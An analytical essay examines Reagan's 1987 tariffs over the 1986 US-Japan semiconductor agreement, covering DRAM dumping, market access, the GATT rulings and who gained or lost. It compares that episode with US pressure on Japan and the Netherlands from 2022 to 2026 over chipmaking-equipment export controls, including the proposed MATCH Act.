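# Reagan's 1987 Tariffs on Japanese Electronics as a Precedent for Pressing Allies over Chip Controls

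## The 1986 semiconductor agreement and the charge that Japan broke it

In April 1987 President Ronald Reagan put 100 percent tariffs on about $300 million of Japanese electronics, accusing Japan of breaking an agreement on semiconductors, or chips, that the two governments signed on September 2, 1986. The episode now comes up in debates about AI because the United States is again pressing Japan over chips. Since 2022 Washington has wanted Japan and the Netherlands to restrict their sales to China of the machines that make advanced chips, including the chips that train and run AI systems.

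The kind of precedent the 1987 tariffs set depends partly on whether Japan broke the 1986 semiconductor agreement. That question is harder to settle than Reagan's announcement suggested.

### How the pressure built up

The quarrel was mostly about one product, the DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), which is the standard memory chip of computers. One firm's DRAMs are nearly interchangeable with another's, and once a factory exists an extra chip costs very little to make. So when demand drops, firms go on producing and prices collapse. This happened in 1985. The price of a 256K DRAM, the newer type then in wide use, fell from $31 to $3 in little more than a year, according to Irwin (1996), in *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry*. Japanese firms had meanwhile gone from under 30 percent of the world DRAM market in 1978 to a peak of 75 percent in 1986. Of the American firms that sold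 DRAMs on the open market, only Texas Instruments and Micron stayed in the business. (Irwin is an economist who worked for the president's Council of Economic Advisers in 1986 and 1987, and his account is cool towards the chipmakers.)

American chipmakers could seek help under two laws. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the president choose whether to retaliate against foreign trade practices that the government finds unfair. The antidumping law covers dumping, which means selling abroad below the home price or below a calculated cost of production. It imposes duties automatically once the Commerce Department finds dumping and the International Trade Commission, a separate federal agency, finds that the dumping has injured an American industry.

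The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the chipmakers' lobby, used only Section 301. Its members included IBM, which bought large numbers of chips and did not want to pay more for them. In its petition of June 14, 1985, the SIA complained that Japan kept foreign chips out, and its main evidence was market shares. American firms had 83 percent of sales in the United States, 55 percent in Europe, 47 percent in other, mainly Asian, markets and 11 percent in Japan. Their share in Japan had hardly changed since 1975, when Japan lifted most of its formal import barriers.

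Micron, a small firm in Idaho, filed a dumping case against older 64K DRAMs ten days after the SIA's petition. Intel, AMD and National Semiconductor followed in September with a case over EPROMs, memory chips that users can erase and reprogram. In December the Commerce Department opened a case on DRAMs of 256K and above without a petition from any company. Clyde Prestowitz, the Commerce official who proposed it, later wrote that "shock treatment" was needed to gain some negotiating leverage.

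In March 1986 the Commerce Department announced preliminary dumping margins, its estimates of how far Japanese prices lay below fair ones. They ran from 21.7 to 188 percent for EPROMs and from 19.8 to nearly 109 percent for the newer DRAMs, and importers had to post bond for these amounts at once. Fujitsu, Hitachi, Toshiba and NEC all denied selling EPROMs below cost, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *4 Japan Firms Deny Dumping Chips in U.S.* (1986). But the denials were of little use because the process was automatic. According to one statement before the Senate Finance Committee (1987), the president had no discretion to do nothing, so Japan could either negotiate or accept the duties.

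Japan also faced the threat of action under Section 301. In May 1986 the House of Representatives voted 408 to 5 to recommend such action if Japan did not agree to open its market. In late June Michael Smith, the deputy US Trade Representative, told the Japanese that the cabinet was ready to retaliate. Irwin says this was apparently a bluff, though a highly credible one. Prestowitz thought nobody would ever know how the cabinet would have voted. The negotiators reached a deal shortly before midnight on July 30, a day before the deadline.

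### What Japan promised

The agreement had three parts, and Japan's obligations became vaguer from one to the next.

The firmest part concerned prices in the United States. The Commerce Department suspended its cases on EPROMs and the newer DRAMs, and in return the Japanese makers reported their costs. From these the department calculated a minimum American price for each company every quarter, as GAO's *Observations on the U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Arrangement* (1987) explains (the GAO, or General Accounting Office, is the auditor that works for Congress). A firm with low costs therefore had a lower floor. The Japanese government added a promise of its own. In the text published as GATT's *Arrangement between the Government of Japan and the Government of the United States of America* (1986), it undertook to "take appropriate actions" under Japanese law to prevent exports to the United States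 below each company's fair value. (GATT, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, was the forerunner of the World Trade Organization.)

A price floor in the United States alone would not have satisfied the SIA. It would have made chips more expensive there than elsewhere, hurting American computer makers, while Japanese firms kept undercutting American chipmakers in other markets. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), which would have to carry out any agreement, had offered such a floor in early 1986. The Americans turned it down because they also wanted an end to third-country dumping, meaning alleged dumping in markets other than the United States and Japan.

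The agreement's commitment on exports to third countries was one weak sentence. "In order to prevent dumping", Japan would "monitor, as appropriate," costs and export prices. The clause does not promise action or set company-specific fair values. It also lacks a procedure like the one for the American market, under which Washington could present evidence of low prices and demand immediate consultations. Irwin thinks the words about preventing dumping imply some measure of responsibility. Perhaps they do, but stating a purpose is not the same as promising to achieve it. The negotiators had written "appropriate actions" into the preceding section on the American market, and could have used the same words for Hong Kong or Singapore if they had wanted the same promise there.

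American officials nonetheless treated the promise as one Japan had made. When Reagan (1986) announced the deal on July 31, he said it would "help prevent" dumping in third countries. By the following April, GAO was listing the prevention of such dumping among Japan's commitments, and *U.S.-Japan Trade War*, a policy paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, said Japan had agreed to "ensure" that no such sales took place.

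The public text gives no number for foreign access to the Japanese market. Japan would "impress upon" its chip producers and users the need to take up foreign firms' offers, and it would set up an organization to help foreigners sell. Both governments agreed that the improvement in access should be "gradual and steady" over the life of the agreement, which ran to July 31, 1991.

The 20 percent figure appeared in a secret letter, *The U.S.-Japan Agreement of 1986 on Semiconductor Products, Side Letter* (1986). In it, the Japanese government "recognizes" the American industry's "expectation" that foreign firms' share of Japan's chip market will be "at least slightly above 20 percent" within five years. The government considers this possible and welcomes it, but adds that the outcome depends on competitive factors, the efforts of foreign sellers and Japanese buyers, and the efforts of both governments.

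The United States was partly responsible for this vagueness. Many of Reagan's officials thought a fixed market share violated free-trade principles, even though Clayton Yeutter, the US Trade Representative, had explicitly asked for 20 percent at a meeting in Tokyo that May. Secrecy let both governments deny that they had divided up a market. Irwin observes that it later suited Japan better, because Japan could deny that it had guaranteed a share while the United States was holding it to a letter that could not be made public.

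The agreement also called for emergency consultations if it failed to meet its objectives. If these did not resolve the problem, either government could end the agreement on sixty days' notice. The agreement provided for no tariffs or other penalties. To impose those, the United States had to go back to Section 301, under which it would itself decide whether Japan had complied.

### The evidence and Japan's reply

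Nobody seriously accused Japan of breaking the agreement's terms on American prices. GAO found that the dumping of DRAMs and EPROMs in the United States had stopped. But this success made the other markets harder to control. The Commerce Department's first price floors were unexpectedly high, and by late September 1986 the American price of a 256K DRAM had almost doubled. No floor applied in Japan, so brokers could buy chips there and resell them abroad at a discount without the manufacturer's involvement. Dealers were rumored to have flown chips from Asia to Canada or Mexico and driven them over the border, some 25,000 to a car trunk.

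Japanese chips almost certainly sold cheaply in third countries. GAO reported that the Commerce Department and American firms both found prices there that were often well below the full cost of production, though nobody had solid figures on how much of the trade went through brokers. By Irwin's account, the Central Intelligence Agency lured sales agents of Oki Electric, a Japanese chipmaker, into selling DRAMs in Hong Kong in March 1987 for less than the company's American floor price, and US trade officials then showed the invoices to Japanese negotiators. The invoices are good evidence that Oki's agents would sell at that price to a buyer who asked, but weak evidence of how common such sales were. The agreement had also set that floor price for sales in the United States, not Hong Kong.

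The evidence on access was a single statistic. Foreign firms had 8.5 percent of the Japanese market in the second quarter of 1986, just before the agreement, and 8.6 percent in the second half of the year. The SIA took this as proof that Japan was not complying. The share rose to 9.0 percent in the first quarter of 1987, but that figure arrived only after the administration had begun preparing to retaliate. A straight line from 8.5 percent to 20 percent over five years would have passed through about 10 percent by then, so Japan was behind. It was behind a schedule that nobody had agreed, though, with more than four years left to run. GAO, working from the public text, thought that demonstrating either compliance or the lack of it was "problematic", because the agreement set neither a target share nor any specific steps for Japan to take. (Foreign firms did eventually pass 20 percent, at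 the end of 1992.)

Japan denied the charge. In its Position Paper of April 1987, quoted at length in the GATT panel report *Japan – Trade in Semi-Conductors* (1988), it maintained that Japanese chips were selling at or above cost in third countries and that MITI had gone beyond its obligations. MITI had cut the value above which a shipment needed an export license from 1 million yen to 50,000 yen, to stop exporters from splitting contracts into small consignments. It had also told chipmakers to cut production to 23 percent below the late-1986 level in the first quarter of 1987 and to 32 percent below it in the second.

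Japan gave a different account before the GATT panel. The European Community had complained that MITI was raising chip prices for European buyers, and Japan answered that its monitoring was "mere watching" and that its requests to companies had no legal force. It is hard to believe both accounts in full, since Japan had reason to sound energetic in Washington and passive in Geneva. Still, the license rule and the production cuts were real measures, and MITI had no statutory power to force a company to reduce its output. The panel ruled in 1988 that the monitoring of third-country prices violated GATT's rules against export restrictions. Doing more of what Washington wanted would therefore have put Japan more clearly in breach of its obligations to other countries.

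In his *Memorandum on Tariff Increases on Japanese Semiconductor Products* (1987), Reagan acknowledged that Japan had taken steps on both access and dumping but called them "inadequate". He wrote that Japan had committed itself "to prevent 'dumping' through monitoring", which treats the purpose of the agreement's third-country clause as a promised result. He also complained that foreign producers still lacked a position in Japan equivalent to that of Japanese firms, although the agreement was only seven months old and had asked for gradual improvement over five years. The complaint about third-country dumping thus had a factual basis, but it was doubtful that the agreement obliged Japan to prevent such dumping. The complaint about access was premature on any reading of the text.

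### Doubts at home, and the decision to enforce

Some American officials had never believed the original case. Economists at the Office of Management and Budget, the Council of Economic Advisers and the Justice Department noted that the SIA had pointed to past Japanese policies but could not name any current government barrier. American firms' share of the Japanese market was about as large as Japanese firms' share of the American market. Japanese chipmakers were also losing money and laying off workers in 1985. The International Trade Commission found injury in the 64K case by four votes to two. One dissenter noted that imports from Japan had fallen from 29.3 percent of American consumption of these chips in 1983 to 13.5 percent in 1985.

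The calculated cost in a dumping case included a profit of at least 8 percent, so a firm could be found to be selling "below cost" while making money. The one Japanese company that supplied verifiable profit figures on 64K DRAMs for early 1985 had earned more than that minimum. In the month of the tariffs, another US agency sided with Oki on a related point in court. The FTC's *Brief by the Federal Trade Commission as Amicus Curiae* (1987) argued that pricing 64K DRAMs below average total cost may have been normal business practice in Japan, and that the Commerce Department should have looked into this before constructing a fair price.

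By the start of 1987 such doubts no longer had much influence inside the administration. Irwin writes that once the agreement existed, even agencies that had opposed it felt obliged to enforce it, because they feared Congress would turn on them over another failed deal with Japan. Chip buyers who disliked the agreement told GAO much the same thing as chip producers, that "a deal's a deal". The statement before the Senate Finance Committee blamed past American inaction, arguing that retaliation would have been unnecessary if Japan had known eight months earlier that the president would insist on the terms.

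At the end of January 1987, the administration gave Japan 60 days to show that it was enforcing the agreement. On March 19, when the administration was already preparing the tariffs, the Senate voted 93 to 0 for a nonbinding resolution from Pete Wilson, a California Republican. The resolution called on the administration to force Japan to comply but stopped just short of asking for retaliation.

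## The 1987 tariffs: design, removal and results

On March 27, eight days after the Senate vote, Reagan announced that he intended to raise tariffs on as much as $300 million of Japanese exports. He cited third-country dumping and poor access to the Japanese market, but said he was keeping the agreement because Japan had announced encouraging steps in recent days (Reagan Library, 1987). The tariffs would start on April 17, which gave Japan three weeks to offer more.

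### Why televisions and not chips

The United States taxed Japanese products other than chips. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tariffs imposed* (1987), the list covered color televisions with screens of 18 to 20 inches, laptop and desktop computers with processors of 16 bits or more, and some power tools, including corded drills, hammers and sanders.

The tariffs could hurt the main Japanese chipmakers without covering chips, because companies such as NEC, Toshiba, Hitachi and Matsushita also sold many other electronics. A tariff on chips would have hurt American computer makers as well, since they depended on Japanese DRAMs. Even the SIA's 1985 petition had recommended sanctions only if American chip users could still get adequate supplies. Buyers could find substitutes for Japanese televisions or drills more easily than for Japanese DRAMs. Reagan said on April 17 that domestic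 or other foreign producers could supply everything on the list (Reagan Library, 1987). Irwin largely agrees, except about laptops.

The choice of target also suited the complaint about access. Bown (2020), in *How the United States Marched the Semiconductor Industry into Its Trade War*, cites an estimate that ten Japanese firms made 80 percent of the country's chips and used 50 percent of all the chips that Japan consumed. So the companies that Washington wanted to charge more for chips abroad were largely the ones it wanted to buy more foreign chips at home. (Neither Reagan nor Irwin gives this as a reason for the list, though.)

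A 100 percent tariff doubles the cost of a product at the border and is meant to stop the trade. The $300 million was therefore the value of the goods on the list, not a fine that Japan had to pay. The administration added $135 million for the injury from third-country dumping to $165 million for the lack of progress on access. According to Irwin, officials argued a good deal about the total, and the Commerce Department had earlier suggested $1 billion. The complaint about access was the weaker of the two, but it accounted for more than half of the final amount.

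Dividing the total this way let the government lift one part and keep the other. Lifting the duties was also legally easy, because the proclamation Reagan signed on April 17 allowed the US Trade Representative to suspend, change or end them by publishing a notice that this was in the national interest (Reagan 1987).

The United States imported $84.6 billion of goods from Japan in 1987, according to Census Bureau figures in the Nautilus Institute's *US-Japan Merchandise Trade Data*. The tariffs covered only about 0.35 percent of that, but they caused a shock because the United States had not retaliated against Japan in this way since the Second World War.

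### Japan's response

Financial markets reacted before the tariffs started. On the Monday after the announcement, the Dow Jones average fell 57 points, as the Los Angeles Times' *Trade Move Holds Risks* reported, and Japanese insurers sold some of their US Treasury bonds because they feared a trade war. Stocks recovered by the end of the week, after Yeutter and the Treasury secretary, James Baker, both said they did not want a trade war.

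Hajime Tamura, the minister in charge of MITI, threatened to "consider" abolishing all or part of the semiconductor agreement if the tariffs went ahead, but Japan kept the agreement after they did. Forty percent of Japan's exports went to the United States, and Japanese officials feared that Congress would target many other products next. Leaving the agreement would presumably also have revived the suspended dumping cases. The ruling party began working on a list of American grievances that included supercomputers, fighter planes and the construction of an airport at Osaka. Some of this would have happened anyway, because Prime Minister Yasuhiro Nakasone was already planning a visit to Washington before the announcement.

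A few days after the tariffs began, Tamura and Yeutter agreed to hold expert talks. The subjects included definitions of dumping and ways to measure improved access, according to a report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. Washington had punished Japan for breaking its promises on dumping and market access before the two governments had agreed on what those promises meant.

The tariffs did little direct damage. By May some companies had stopped shipping to the United States and were selling stock they already held there, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Inventory Eases Sting of Penalty Tariffs*. Most television makers had American factories, whose output escaped the duties, and makers of computers and power tools were hurrying to start or expand production in theirs. The companies that suffered had small stocks and no plants abroad, and some lost as much as a quarter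 of their American sales.

The affair strengthened MITI. It had been asking chipmakers to produce less and charge more, and many of them had ignored it. One of the least cooperative was reportedly the Japanese subsidiary of Texas Instruments. MITI could now point to the tariffs as a consequence of ignoring its requests. Irwin mentions reports that some MITI officials were secretly pleased about the tariffs for this reason.

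Japan took the tariffs to GATT but never got a ruling. Minutes of the GATT Council show that Japan's representative warned on April 15 that the tariffs would violate Articles I and II, which forbid discrimination between members and hold each member to the tariff limits it has accepted. The American representative disagreed and said Washington was still considering the measures. Two days later Japan formally requested consultations, the first step in a dispute, in a letter that appears in GATT's *United States – Unilateral Measures on Imports of Certain Japanese Products* (1987).

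In June, Raghavan (1987) reported in *Disputes and Tensions Among Majors Reflected in Council* that Japan was complaining of delays in starting the consultations and that the Americans blamed their senior officials' schedules. His sources at GATT thought the United States was in no hurry because delay kept up the pressure on Japan. The European Community's ministers considered the American tariffs inconsistent with GATT, but they also asked for proposals for a 100 percent duty of their own in case Japan diverted the goods to Europe. In November, Japan threatened to ask for a dispute panel, and the American delegation did not reply, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Japan warned the United States to remove* (1987). The WTO's *Participation in GATT Disputes (1948-1995)* shows that GATT never set up a panel on the complaint.

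### How the tariffs came off

The tariffs imposed over dumping, which covered $135 million of goods, ended first. In June 1987, just before a summit of the G7 industrial countries, Reagan lifted them on $51 million of goods. In *Statement on Japan-United States Semiconductor Trade*, Reagan (1987) gave as his reason that third-country dumping was declining for one product. Irwin thinks diplomacy was also a factor. On November 4, Reagan announced that he was suspending the tariffs on the remaining $84 million because dumping had ceased for both DRAMs and EPROMs.

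Reagan also relayed Japan's assurance that there were no quantitative restrictions on the production, supply or shipment of chips. That assurance is hard to reconcile with MITI's instruction to Japanese chipmakers earlier in the year to cut production. The SIA had denounced those cuts as an attempt to create artificial shortages, a complaint that Irwin calls baffling. American chipmakers wanted Japanese firms to charge more without selling less, and it is hard to see how those firms could have done so in a market for nearly identical chips.

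The tariffs on the remaining $165 million of imports stayed in force until 1991. Bown writes that they ended when Japan "finally neared" the 20 percent target, but this conflicts with Irwin's figures, which put the foreign share of the Japanese market at 13.4 percent in the first quarter of 1991. In Irwin's account, the 1986 agreement was about to expire, and the Americans wanted to move the 20 percent figure from the secret letter into the public text. Japan resisted, then accepted in exchange for the end of the tariffs.

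In the new agreement, reached on June 4, 1991, Japan recognized the American industry's expectation that the foreign share would exceed 20 percent by the end of 1992. The text adds that this is "neither a guarantee, a ceiling, nor a floor." After four years, the United States gave up the tariffs in return for public recognition of an expectation that Japan had already recognized in private, with a later deadline and that disclaimer.

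### Dumping, prices and the GATT ruling

The agreement's price floors had stopped dumping in the United States before April 1987, so the tariffs did not cause that change. Dumping in third countries had largely ended by the agreement's first anniversary. Irwin writes that the retaliation convinced Japanese firms to follow MITI's directives more closely.

The price data fit this account only roughly. According to figures the United States gave the GATT panel on the European complaint, the contract price of a 256K DRAM in Europe was $1.90 from early February to early April 1987, $2.15 on April 20 and $2.50 by the middle of June. But Japan's own figures for its export prices to Europe, in yen, show no clear trend over the same months. The panel found only some evidence of a rise. MITI had also begun the production cuts before the tariffs started, while Japan was under threat of retaliation.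 The tariffs probably made companies comply sooner and more fully, but it is not known how much sooner.

This success hurt chip buyers in other countries. Singapore told the panel that DRAM prices there had risen from $1.80 to at least $2.70 and that deliveries that used to take four to six weeks now took up to three months. Hong Kong and Brazil also complained of higher prices.

The panel rejected Japan's defense that MITI's requests had no legal force. It held that GATT's Article XI, which bans most export restrictions, covers any government measure, binding or not. It asked whether companies had enough reason to comply with MITI's requests and whether the restriction depended essentially on government action, and it found that both were true. Companies knew that Japan had given Washington an undertaking and would suffer if they undercut it, and MITI was collecting enough information on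 costs and prices to identify anyone who did. The panel also condemned delays of up to three months in granting export licenses. But it rejected the other main European charge, that Japan was favoring American chips over European ones in its own market.

GATT's Council adopted the panel report on May 4, 1988 (Raghavan, 1988, *Semi-Conductor Panel Report Adopted, But*). Japan then announced that it would stop monitoring prices in third countries.

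### The Japanese market

The tariffs look much less effective on market access. The foreign share was 9.0 percent in the first quarter of 1987 and only 13.4 percent four years later, even though the $165 million in sanctions had been in force for nearly all that time. It had slipped a little since late 1989. Over the next seven quarters, during which the tariffs ended, it rose by almost seven points, to 20.2 percent at the end of 1992. By the middle of 1993 it had fallen to nearly 18 percent.

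Japanese buyers may well have feared a second round of tariffs after the first ended. In March 1992 the SIA was warning that the new agreement stood "at the threshold of failure" and calling for decisive action. If that fear led buyers to choose more foreign chips, it would be an argument for the value of a credible threat, but it would not show that four years of actual tariffs raised the foreign share of Japan's chip market.

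Irwin attributes the gradual part of the increase to MITI's pressure on chip buyers and to American firms' greater presence in Japan. He attributes the last jump, which surprised almost everyone, to weakness in the Japanese economy. Others have suggested that Japanese demand shifted towards the kinds of chips that Americans made best, or that the sales came from new products such as Intel's 486 processor. Irwin says detailed sales figures largely fail to support either explanation.

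MITI's pressure on chip buyers is the explanation most favorable to the tariffs, but that pressure began before the tariffs did. MITI wrote to the major chip users in September 1986, the month the agreement was signed. Its minister met the ten largest users in March and May 1987, just before and just after the tariffs began, and the ministry wrote again in July. The timing suggests that retaliation made MITI try harder. Nobody can say what share foreign firms would have reached without the tariffs, through the letters, Japan's sales center and the ordinary growth of American business in Japan. The target also counted all foreign firms, not just American ones, and Japanese import statistics presented to the GATT panel showed sales from other countries growing faster than sales from the United States.

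### Who gained and who paid

The price of a 256K DRAM rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988, although chips of that age normally get cheaper. Irwin attributes the rise mainly to a surge in demand from computer makers and to the production cuts, which had by then affected investment in new capacity. Long-term supply prices inside Japan hardly changed.

Japanese chipmakers profited greatly from this. Market analysts estimated their 1988 profits on the newer 1M DRAM chip alone at $1.2 billion, four times the value of the goods that Reagan had taxed. Bown notes that some firms used the money for research and for equipment to make the next generation of chips. Korean firms, which the agreement did not cover, also benefited. South Korea's share of American chip imports rose from about 8 percent in 1988 to 15 percent in 1989, though a change in customs categories between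 those years makes the comparison rough. High prices helped Samsung grow, but it had begun making DRAMs before the agreement, using technology licensed from Micron.

The economists Gary Hufbauer and Kimberly Elliott made a rough estimate of the gains and losses, which Irwin reports:

| Group | Estimated effect |
| --- | --- |
| American chip producers | gain of $260 million |
| Foreign chip producers | gain of $835 million |
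| American chip buyers | loss of $1.2 billion |
| Jobs in the American chip industry | about 2,300 more |

By these figures, American buyers lost over four times as much as American producers gained, and each extra job cost buyers about $520,000. Irwin calls the calculation back-of-the-envelope, so the exact figures may be unreliable. It also measures the effect of restricting chip sales, whereas the tariffs fell on televisions, computers and tools and cost American consumers little. But the effects of the restrictions and the tariffs are hard to separate, because if the tariffs made Japanese firms obey MITI, they helped both to end third-country dumping and to raise the price of memory.

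The price rise ended the chipmakers' control of American policy. Early in 1989 the heads of IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Tandem founded the Computer Systems Policy Project to represent chip buyers. The group opposed the SIA's attempt to have Japan named a priority target for trade action, and it wanted to scrap the agreement or at least its price floors. American trade officials told the two lobbies to reach a compromise. In October 1990 the lobbies did, declaring the antidumping provisions a success and asking the government to stop setting price floors. The 1991 agreement dropped the floors, as the lobbies had asked.

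Defenders of the agreement argue that it saved American chipmakers when Japanese competition was about to drive them out of business. Some evidence supports this. Texas Instruments made up to 60 percent of its 1988 profits from DRAMs, and Micron's sales grew sixfold between 1986 and 1988. American chipmakers' worldwide market share stopped falling in the mid-1980s. The EPROM market also offers some support, since several American firms had stayed in it, Japanese producers had a smaller share, and prices did not rise sharply as they did for DRAMs. Defenders can fairly say that buyers are safer when domestic suppliers survive.

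However, the help reached few companies. None of the American firms that had left the DRAM business returned. Several of them backed a joint venture, U.S. Memories, which collapsed in January 1990 because it could not raise enough money or find enough committed customers. Intel prospered in microprocessors, which the price floors did not cover, and from 1988 the industry also received $100 million a year from the Defense Department for a research consortium, Sematech. The defenders' best example is Micron, which by about 2000 was one of four companies that supplied 80 percent of the world's DRAMs. Two of the other three, Samsung and Hynix, were Korean.

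## American pressure on Japan and the Netherlands over chipmaking equipment, 2022 to 2026

Samsung, Micron and every other producer of advanced chips depend on chipmaking equipment, and nearly all the best machines come from American, Dutch and Japanese companies. The United States can use export controls, which are government limits on selling certain goods, software or services to named countries or buyers, to stop the American company Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China. But China could still make its own if it could buy the machines, and American law alone doesn't determine who sells those.

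Lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon with light, are the hardest chipmaking machines to replace. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns, and the Dutch government has never licensed the export of one to China. ASML also leads in the older immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, where its only rival is Nikon of Japan. A factory can print finer patterns with a DUV machine by exposing the same layer several times. This method is slower and wastes more chips, but the Chinese chipmaker SMIC used it to produce a fairly advanced processor for Huawei's phones in 2023.

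Tokyo Electron, the largest Japanese toolmaker, sells machines that coat silicon wafers with light-sensitive chemicals, deposit thin films and etch patterns into them. It competes with two American companies, Applied Materials and Lam Research, in deposition and etching. If only the American companies have to stop selling to a Chinese factory, Tokyo Electron can take the order. The United States has no lithography company to restrict. So controls that cover only American firms reduce those firms' sales and may not hurt China much.

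### From acting alone to a joint understanding

The United States first acted alone, on October 7, 2022, when the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and of equipment for factories making advanced processors or memory. It also barred American citizens and residents from helping such factories without a license, even if they worked for foreign companies. ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China.

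Part of the October package relied on the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. A chip made in Taiwan can fall under the rule if its designers used American software or its manufacturer used American machines. Washington had used the rule in 2020 to cut Huawei off from Taiwanese chip factories. In 2022 it applied the rule to advanced chips, but it did not use the rule to stop Dutch and Japanese companies from selling their own machines. It asked the Dutch and Japanese governments to stop those sales instead.

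The three governments reached an understanding in late January 2023 but published no text, so outsiders can judge it only by what each country did next. Japan began requiring export licenses for 23 types of equipment on July 23, 2023, without naming China as the target. The Dutch rules took effect on September 1 and covered ASML's more capable immersion DUV machines and some deposition equipment, but not two older immersion models. That October, the United States restricted exports of those two models to advanced Chinese factories, basing its authority on their American content. The Netherlands took over licensing of the two models in September 2024 and extended its controls to some measuring and inspection equipment in April 2025.

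Neither Japan nor the Netherlands copied the American ban on citizens helping advanced Chinese chip factories, which left a large gap in the controls on servicing. Lithography machines need regular calibration, spare parts and software updates, so a ban on servicing would gradually reduce the output of the machines China already has, which a ban on sales does not affect. The Dutch required licences for some parts and software, but ASML could go on maintaining machines in China.

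The 2023 understanding does not seem to have closed the Chinese market. According to its annual reports, ASML's sales in China were about €2.9 billion in 2022, €7.3 billion in 2023 and €10.2 billion in 2024. Many of these machines were for ordinary chips, and Chinese companies were probably buying early because they expected tighter rules.

In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that American officials had told allies the United States might use the foreign direct product rule if companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron kept giving China access to advanced technology. That December the Commerce Department extended the rule to more chipmaking equipment but exempted exports from Japan, the Netherlands and some other countries, though not South Korea or Taiwan. The exemption rewarded governments that had their own controls, and Washington could withdraw it.

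### What the MATCH Act would do

The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act) would turn that possibility into a deadline. The bill's original text, written in March 2026, would require the Commerce and State Departments to start negotiating at once with "allied supplier countries" (U.S. House of Representatives, *MATCH Act*, 2026). These countries make the covered equipment and are not countries of concern, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

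Washington would ask each ally for two sets of controls. One would stop sales of the most important equipment to any factory in China, except existing plants that foreign companies own and operate. The other would cover almost anything that particular Chinese facilities might buy, as well as servicing.

The equipment list starts with machines that no country of concern makes in large volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's. The original bill also requires the list to include some equipment regardless of performance, including all immersion DUV machines and certain etching and deposition tools. The list would therefore cover the older ASML models that the Dutch controls left out in 2023.

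The facilities include any factory in China that makes advanced chips, again with an exception for existing foreign-owned plants. They also include any facility that SMIC or the memory makers CXMT and YMTC own or have ever owned, and the original bill adds Huawei and the chipmaker Hua Hong. The text covers Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment too, so that they cannot use allied parts to build replacements for allied machines. It also covers companies that have a joint venture or research agreement with one of these firms.

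Allies would have 150 days to adopt the controls or measures with the same practical effect. The two departments would then have to certify to Congress that every allied supplier country had done so, or list those that had not. The United States would have to impose its own controls on exports by companies from the listed countries. It could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, but only if an ally was already taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards matching the American rules.

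The American claim to jurisdiction would cover any Dutch or Japanese machine made with American technology or containing any controlled American content, whereas the usual threshold for China is 25 percent. It would also cover any machine containing a chip designed or made with American technology. Nearly all modern chips presumably are, so the claim could cover almost any machine with electronics in it.

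The bill also offers the simpler method of restricting what foreign companies may do with American parts they already need. ASML makes light sources in San Diego for its machines, so it could not easily ignore such a rule. If an ally later adopted matching controls, the United States could lift its own, but it would have to reimpose them if the ally weakened its rules. The law would expire after five years.

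Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, offered a milder text for the House Foreign Affairs Committee in April. Baumgartner (2026), in *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170*, gave allies more time and loosened the servicing rule. In June he filed a further version as an addition to the annual defense bill, Baumgartner (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. The main differences are these:

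| Provision | Original bill, March | Committee version, April | Defense-bill amendment, June |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days | 240 days |
| One-time extension | up to 90 days | up to 60 days | up to 60 days |
| Allied licenses for sales to listed facilities | always refused | normally refused | normally refused |
| Servicing at listed facilities | license needed, always refused | license needed | license needed |
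| Huawei and Hua Hong | named | not named | not named |
| Equipment that must be covered | all immersion DUV machines, other named tools and anything already needing a US license for China | certain entries on the US control list, plus equipment for which the US or an ally already normally refuses licenses | certain entries on the US control list |

Some of these changes are smaller than they look. A Huawei factory that made advanced chips would still count as a listed facility. The later versions no longer name immersion DUV machines, but they cite a control-list entry for lithography and drop one of that entry's technical limits, which appears to keep the older immersion models covered. If an ally refused, all three texts would require the United States to prohibit that ally's sales to the listed facilities.

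The longer deadline is still a real concession. Counting from the understanding of late January 2023, Japan took about 177 days to bring its first controls into force and the Netherlands about 217, so both would have missed a 150-day deadline but met a 240-day one. However, giving allies more time also gives Chinese companies more time to stockpile machines, a risk noted in the bill.

The June amendment also requires American officials to consult allies when they draw up the equipment list, and it lets them report to Congress in confidence. That could make it easier for an allied government to give way without appearing to. But both later versions would have the Commerce Department write directly to the heads of companies in allied countries when American controls took effect, describing their legal obligations and the penalties for breaking them. A Dutch minister might find those letters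 harder to accept than another 90 days of negotiation.

### The case for the bill and the objections

In the bill's opening section, the sponsors argue that AI is changing the military balance and that the equipment needed to make advanced chips is one of the few things the United States and its allies still control. China is exploiting gaps between their rules, and its toolmakers are trying to end its dependence on foreign machines. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who supports the bill, put the aim more simply: "Don't send chips to China, don't send equipment to make those chips to China".

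The bill also has a commercial aim, which is a "level global playing field". Later versions forbid using the extension in ways that would harm American companies' technological lead over allied ones, and specify that the law does not require the United States to adopt controls that its allies don't match. American toolmakers have a fair complaint, since they have lost orders that their competitors could accept. But these clauses make it easier for Europeans to suspect that the bill is partly about market share. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, was already arguing in September 2024 that American restrictions were becoming more "economically motivated" and harder to justify on security grounds.

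The Dutch government objects above all to the United States deciding what ASML may export. In *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, Stanciuc (2026) reported on November 18 that the government had told Politico the bill's reach over ASML was unacceptable between partners. A week later the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told the Dutch parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". He also said that ASML might be unable to do any business in China if the bill passed, Quell (2026) reported in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*.

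That may overstate what the later versions would do, because they allow licenses for servicing and exempt some older equipment. ASML still has a lot to lose, since it has told investors to expect about 20 percent of this year's revenue to come from China. In October, IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reported that up to $9 billion in sales was at risk, citing the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad. That estimate is probably an upper limit, because the article describes the bill as barring both sales and servicing.

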